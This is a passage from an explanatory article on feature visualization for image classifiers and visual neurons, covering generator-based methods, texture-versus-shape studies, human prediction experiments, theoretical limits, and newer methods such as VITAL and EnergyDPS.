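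The original training photographs help to explain this. Only 2% of the school bus pictures and 4% of the Irish terrier pictures were canonical, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, which DGN-AM usually drew whole. So the partial views seem to come from the variety of photographs in the class, and the generator can draw the whole object. The test has the same limit as the altered classes, since the new network had to separate canonical views from the others. The canonical classes were also small. The school bus class had only about 26 canonical pictures (2% of about 1,300), and the researchers added altered copies to match the size of the other classes.

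### Whole objects or texture

From these images, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a classifier captures much of an object's overall structure, even in its last layer. The earlier work on fooling images had suggested instead that a classifier often learns only the colours and textures that separate one class from another. Both conclusions rest on synthetic images, and each method biases the images towards the conclusion drawn from them. Gradient ascent without a good prior rarely produces a whole object, while a generator trained on photographs tends to draw one.

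Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested classifiers directly. They had people and networks classify 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet (which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet) and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

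These figures show which cue determines the classification when cues conflict, but a network may also hold information that doesn't determine its decisions. Hermann and Chen (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they could decode shape from the hidden layers of networks that mostly classified by texture. This could explain how DGN-AM draws whole objects. Its generator works from fc6 codes, which can contain an object's layout even if the class neuron makes little use of it.

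Later studies have found problems with the conflict test. The texture in its pictures covers the background as well as the object. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed it from the background, shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks, though the networks were unchanged. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained.

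In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the pictures into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. By this measure, the network relied mainly on local shape (the contours of an object's parts), and modern training methods reduced that reliance.

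So "texture" may be the wrong name for what these networks use, but the result still doesn't support the strong claim about whole objects. The ResNet-50 lost little accuracy when the pieces of its pictures were shuffled, so its class neurons probably respond to a shuffled object nearly as well as to a whole one. If CaffeNet is similar, the generator supplies much of the arrangement in a DGN-AM image. Burgert and colleagues didn't test CaffeNet, and they chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such pictures may be unusually easy to recognize in pieces.

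### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM usually produces nearly the same picture from every random start. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it produced close-ups of a flower on a green background, much like the nine photographs that most strongly activate the neuron. Other cardoon photographs are more varied. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* attributes this lack of variety to gradient ascent, which moves toward a maximum. Showing the range of images that suit a class requires sampling, which visits images in proportion to their probability.

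For a class y, the probability of an image x is

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is high for images that look natural, and p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor contributes its own gradient. Applied to codes instead of pixels, this gives an update with three parts:

h ← h + ε₁ ∂log p(h)/∂h + ε₂ ∂log p(y | h)/∂h + noise of size ε₃

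The ε₁ term moves the code towards the codes of typical photographs of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class. The noise lets the search move from one composition to another.

Earlier methods fit the same formula with terms missing. Plain gradient ascent has only the class term. L2 decay adds a very simple prior in which pixel values follow a bell curve around the average picture, and DGN-AM uses the same kind of prior for codes. None of these methods adds noise, so any variety has to come from the starting point. DGN-AM also has a slightly different class term. It raises the class neuron's activation before softmax, while the formula uses the logarithm of the softmax probability, which also increases when the activations of competing classes fall.

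The prior gradient is difficult to compute because nobody has a formula for p(h). Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove added noise from codes. The correction R(h) − h points from an unusual code towards a more typical one, and for small noise of variance σ² it is approximately σ² times the prior gradient. A separate autoencoder for codes barely improved on DGN-AM. It worked better to use the generator and CaffeNet together as R, by drawing an image from the code and running it back through CaffeNet to get a new code.

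The formula motivated the method, but the researchers chose its final form by trial and error. In the version with the best images, ε₁ was 10⁻⁵, ε₂ was 1 and ε₃ was only 10⁻¹⁷, so there was almost no noise. This version still moved between compositions much faster than DGN-AM, which the researchers attribute to the learned prior. They also trained its generator without noise, so the mathematical argument for R(h) − h no longer strictly applies.

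For "volcano", the samples ranged from dormant peaks to glowing eruptions, by day and by night. They were still less varied than photographs, with an average similarity of 0.23 between pictures of the same class, compared with 0.10 for real ImageNet images. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, some unrecognizable images still scored highly, so even a learned prior doesn't exclude fooling images.

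The method can also sample images for a hidden neuron, which is another way to find its facets. For channel 196 of conv5, known from the toolbox work as a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets.

### Images for neurons in the brain

Gradient ascent needs the network's weights, which nobody has for a brain. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) therefore kept a generator that inverts fc6 codes but replaced gradient ascent with a genetic algorithm, in a method called XDREAM. It began with 40 codes and showed each resulting image to a macaque for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded how strongly a neuron or small group of neurons fired. The ten codes with the strongest responses went into the next round unchanged, along with 30 new codes made by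 mixing and mutating the more successful ones. An experiment ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

The researchers ran 46 experiments in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In 45 of them, firing in response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the rounds, almost always increasing. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of them. Some synthetic images resembled faces or bodies, and others matched no familiar object. An image evolved for one recording site resembled a masked and gowned member of the animal-care staff, whom the monkey saw daily.

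Researchers can't show a monkey every photograph in ImageNet, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on artificial neurons. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron, the best of more than 1.4 million photographs gave an activation of 40.55, and the synthetic image gave 72.42. Synthetic images also gave higher activations than the best photograph for most neurons in much deeper networks, including a 269-layer ResNet. DGN-AM's poorer images for ResNet-50 therefore probably don't mean that the generator can't excite such networks, since an image can activate a neuron strongly without being recognizable.

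Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used the same kind of generator in over 250 experiments on two macaques. The final images excited the recording site more than the first ones in over 90% of experiments in the early visual areas V1 and V2. In the inferior temporal cortex, they did so in 71% of experiments on one animal and 83% on the other. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* used a similar search to study the human amygdala, but optimized images for computer models of its responses rather than the responses themselves.

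In all this work, part of what the images show could still come from the generator. To address this, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches side by side for the same site in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. One used DeePSim, the Dosovitskiy and Brox generator with a 4,096-number code, whose images mostly look like textures. The other used BigGAN, which draws realistic pictures of objects from a 256-number code. The table shows how many searches significantly increased firing in each area, with areas ordered from early to late in visual processing. PIT is the posterior part of the inferior temporal cortex.

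| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Artificial neurons behaved differently. DeePSim gave higher activations than BigGAN in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the final classification layer.

The two images for a site usually looked different overall but shared local features, although the measured overlap was modest. For one PIT site, BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and both excited the site about equally. The bird's neck has the same curve, so the curve is better evidence of what the site responds to than the rest of the bird, which may just reflect BigGAN's training on pictures of whole objects.

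## Do synthesized images show how a network handles real photographs?

Each of these methods involves a choice about how closely its images should resemble photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) ordered these choices from the weakest prior to the strongest. Plain gradient ascent, at the weak end, produces noise. Blurring and total variation penalize fine detail. Jitter and similar techniques randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so the only patterns that build up are those that still excite the neuron after these changes. A learned prior, such as the generator in DGN-AM, restricts the image much more. Dataset examples are the extreme case because they have to be real photographs.

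Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert saw a trade-off in choosing how strong a prior to use. With a weak prior, the image may contain patterns that never occur in photographs, so it may reveal little about how the network behaves in use. A stronger prior makes the image look realistic, but the image may then include things that merely tend to appear alongside whatever excites the neuron. The control experiments for DGN-AM ruled out only the simplest version of this problem.

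Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's own method combined random shifts, rotations and rescaling with a different way of storing the image. The ascent adjusts waves that add up to the image, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes (a Fourier representation), instead of pixel values. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, and the method scales the waves to match, so a step along the gradient changes broad structure more, and fine detail less, than it would with pixels. The method also separates the colours, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Storing the image this way doesn't change which image has the highest activation, but it can change which local peak the ascent reaches. They couldn't tell whether the new representation only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

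They argued that optimization has an advantage over searching through photographs because it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, someone who has studied a neuron's synthetic images should be good at predicting which photographs will excite it.

### Can people predict a neuron's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels of GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. These reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly, which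 a random guess would get right 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With one reference image instead of eighteen, those scores fell to about 64% and 73%. People who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. People did slightly better on channels hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant, so hand-picking may matter less than critics had feared.

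So the synthetic images carry information about the channel, but photographs carry more. One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test also used photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network treats natural images, so this is the right test. That seems fair, but the test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range, so the strongly activating one probably looked much like the reference photographs. A synthetic image therefore gains little in this test by showing something the top photographs miss, such as the dog-face channel's response to flowers that the toolbox's images revealed. The extreme photographs also made the task as easy as possible, and people would probably do worse on photographs with intermediate activations.

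The experiments tested only the 2017 method, so they don't show how the toolbox's regularizers, the multifaceted method or DGN-AM would have scored. They also didn't test synthetic images and photographs together, which is how the toolbox presents them.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines neuron activity inside the network. If a synthetic image shows what the "cat" neuron responds to in photographs, it should activate many of the same earlier-layer neurons as a photograph of a cat does.

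They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each class neuron in GoogLeNet, again with the 2017 method. For each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. They then rescaled the results so that 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class.

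In the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed aeroplane would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the synthetic images' poor result. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more similar to each other than a synthetic image was to photographs of its class.

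Low scores in the earliest layers aren't very worrying, since an image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. Low scores matter more in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their measurements support this for class neurons and the 2017 method, but they didn't run the comparison for hidden neurons.

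A high score wouldn't prove that an image is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would score high, even though the neuron doesn't respond to the cow. Images from a generator like DGN-AM's could score high for the same reason.

The paper also shows that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it handles photographs.

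### What a neuron's extremes can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what an observer can reliably infer from any such image. They treat a neuron as a function f that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. The observer receives a perfect feature visualization, which consists of the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The observer applies some rule to predict f(x) for other images x.

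An observer who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the observer knows only that f is a neural network. For any rule and any visualization, there is a network with that visualization whose activation for some image is at least half the range away from the prediction.

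For example, suppose the activation depends on a single number x, and is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. It could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1, or it could climb to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Both functions fit the visualization, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction of the activation there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

A second theorem shows that the observer can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. Guarantees require strong assumptions, for example that f is constant or is a straight line in one variable. The observer can also reliably tell which of the two activations f(x) is closer to if they know that f changes slowly enough from one image to the next.

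These worst-case results show that misleading cases exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces them. The same reasoning would apply to someone who saw only the most and least activating photographs, yet Borowski's participants were right 92% of the time with those. Trained networks are evidently regular enough for people to generalize from the extremes in many cases, but an observer cannot know in advance which neurons will be the exceptions.

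Some preliminary evidence suggests that simpler neurons are easier to understand. For 84 neurons in GoogLeNet, people's predictions tended to be better when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the ascent (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of simplicity showed no significant relationship.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful for studying hidden neurons. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

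### Borrowing statistics from photographs

Newer methods try to keep the image closer to photographs without a generator. MACO (Fel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of waves as the 2017 method. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes how MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of a typical image and optimizes only the phases. This prevents fine waves from becoming stronger than they are in photographs, but the ascent can still arrange the waves into repeated fragments.

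VITAL adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference images, rather than maximizing a neuron's activation. The reference images are 50 photographs of the class for a class neuron, or the image patches that most excite a hidden neuron.

To compare distributions, VITAL sorts each channel's activations and matches them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 9 and 1 at three positions in the new image, and the sorted reference values average 0, 2 and 5. VITAL pushes the 1 towards 0, the 4 towards 2 and the 9 towards 5. This matching discourages repetition, because an image with ten ostrich heads would have too many high values in any channel that responds to heads. But it doesn't determine where the head should go, which may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated scenes and fine structure, such as a Persian cat's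 face.

For hidden neurons, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, which it estimates with layer-wise relevance propagation. This helps leave out features such as the grass behind an animal, which activate other neurons but contribute little to the chosen one.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-50 by using CLIP to classify each class neuron's image. They also had 42 people use the images to predict how changes to a photograph, such as covering part of it, would affect a neuron.

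| Images | CLIP names the class | People correct, class neurons | People correct, hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 6.73% | 90.48% | 87.30% |
| MACO | 12.87% | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| VITAL | 66.62% | 100% | 95.24% |
| Real photographs | 69.11% | not tested | not tested |

An image can become much easier to recognize without becoming much more useful for predicting what a neuron does. CLIP recognized VITAL's images about five times as often as MACO's, but people's predictions for hidden neurons improved by only about six percentage points. That is partly because people were already doing well with the older methods. The study also covered only four class neurons and nine hidden ones.

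The clarity of VITAL's images also depends on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's score fell to 47.30%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.93% of the images to the intended class, almost the same share as for the clearer images, so some of the clarity must come from the photographs and not from the neuron.

The standard VITAL image for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by relevance, mainly the cap and its colouring remained. They describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

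### Sampling with a diffusion model

EnergyDPS, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaces the search for one best image with sampling. It looks for a distribution of images that has a chosen average activation and otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x). If Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, defines "close", the answer is

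q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly it counts. This resembles the formula behind Plug and Play Generative Networks, with exp(β s(x)) in place of the class probability.

Suppose there were only two possible images, a common one with probability 90% and activation 1, and a rare one with probability 10% and activation 3. With β = 0, the rare image's probability stays at 10%. It rises to about 45% with β = 1 and about 86% with β = 2. The common image becomes less likely but always keeps some probability, whereas a list of top photographs would leave it out.

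A diffusion model supplies p(x). The model starts with noise and removes it in many small steps to generate an image. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation for that estimate, and moves the unfinished image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, which they found with a sparse autoencoder variant. They tuned the methods they compared to reach similar activations. Raters saw four images per feature, without knowing which method had made them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. Four human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for prompts that make an image generator produce strongly activating pictures. Two AI raters also put EnergyDPS first,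 with scores of 2.90 and 3.09.

This is good evidence that the images are clearer, but the raters didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to new photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than methods that optimize an image directly.

### High activation and clear images

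The DGN-AM paper reported, without figures, that an image's activation didn't predict how recognizable it was. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found something similar for TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain activity, measured by fMRI, from the activations of a network trained on video. They used gradient ascent on Fourier waves, with no learned prior, to make images for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each.

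For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, every starting point produced facial features, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. Colour and greyscale images reached almost the same activation (0.343 and 0.339), but allowing colour covered the face with fine, unnatural texture. A photograph of a real face reached only 0.080. This is a single photograph, but the large gap suggests that the optimized image exaggerates whatever the model responds to and isn't a typical example of it. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing among several results by eye, so their method also relies on human judgement, as the earlier ones did.

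Their study has one advantage over most work on classifiers, because neuroscientists already know roughly what these regions respond to. The images for V1 contained small edges, as expected. Those for MT, which responds to motion, contained streaks like the ones in a photograph of something moving fast, even though the ascent could produce only still images. For a region that responds to places, though, the ascent produced parallel lines that don't obviously look like scenes. Someone without the background knowledge would have easily recognized the face area's preference but probably missed the place region's.

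All these methods run a new search or a guided sampling process for every image. Vis-Lens, which Zhao, Walker and colleagues (2026) present in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoids this by doing most of the computation in advance. For a chosen neuron or brain region, it trains a small network to compress CLIP's representations of photographs into codes. Training pulls the codes of photographs with positive responses towards one point and the rest towards another, and it pulls more tightly when the response is stronger. To make a preferred image, Vis-Lens moves a photograph's code towards the first point and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result.

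Zhao and colleagues tested Vis-Lens mainly on brain data, using a separate model to predict each region's response. They compared it with BrainACTIV, which moves CLIP's representation along a single straight line. Vis-Lens lowered predicted activity more than BrainACTIV in all seven regions. It raised predicted activity more in three regions, less in three, and equally in one. For artificial networks, the comparison with BrainACTIV covers only two example units, one of which seemed to respond to insects on green plants.

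The neuron isn't used to generate the image, so researchers still have to run the finished image through the network to check whether it activates the neuron. Zhao and colleagues also warn that biases in the training data for CLIP and the diffusion model may carry over into the images.
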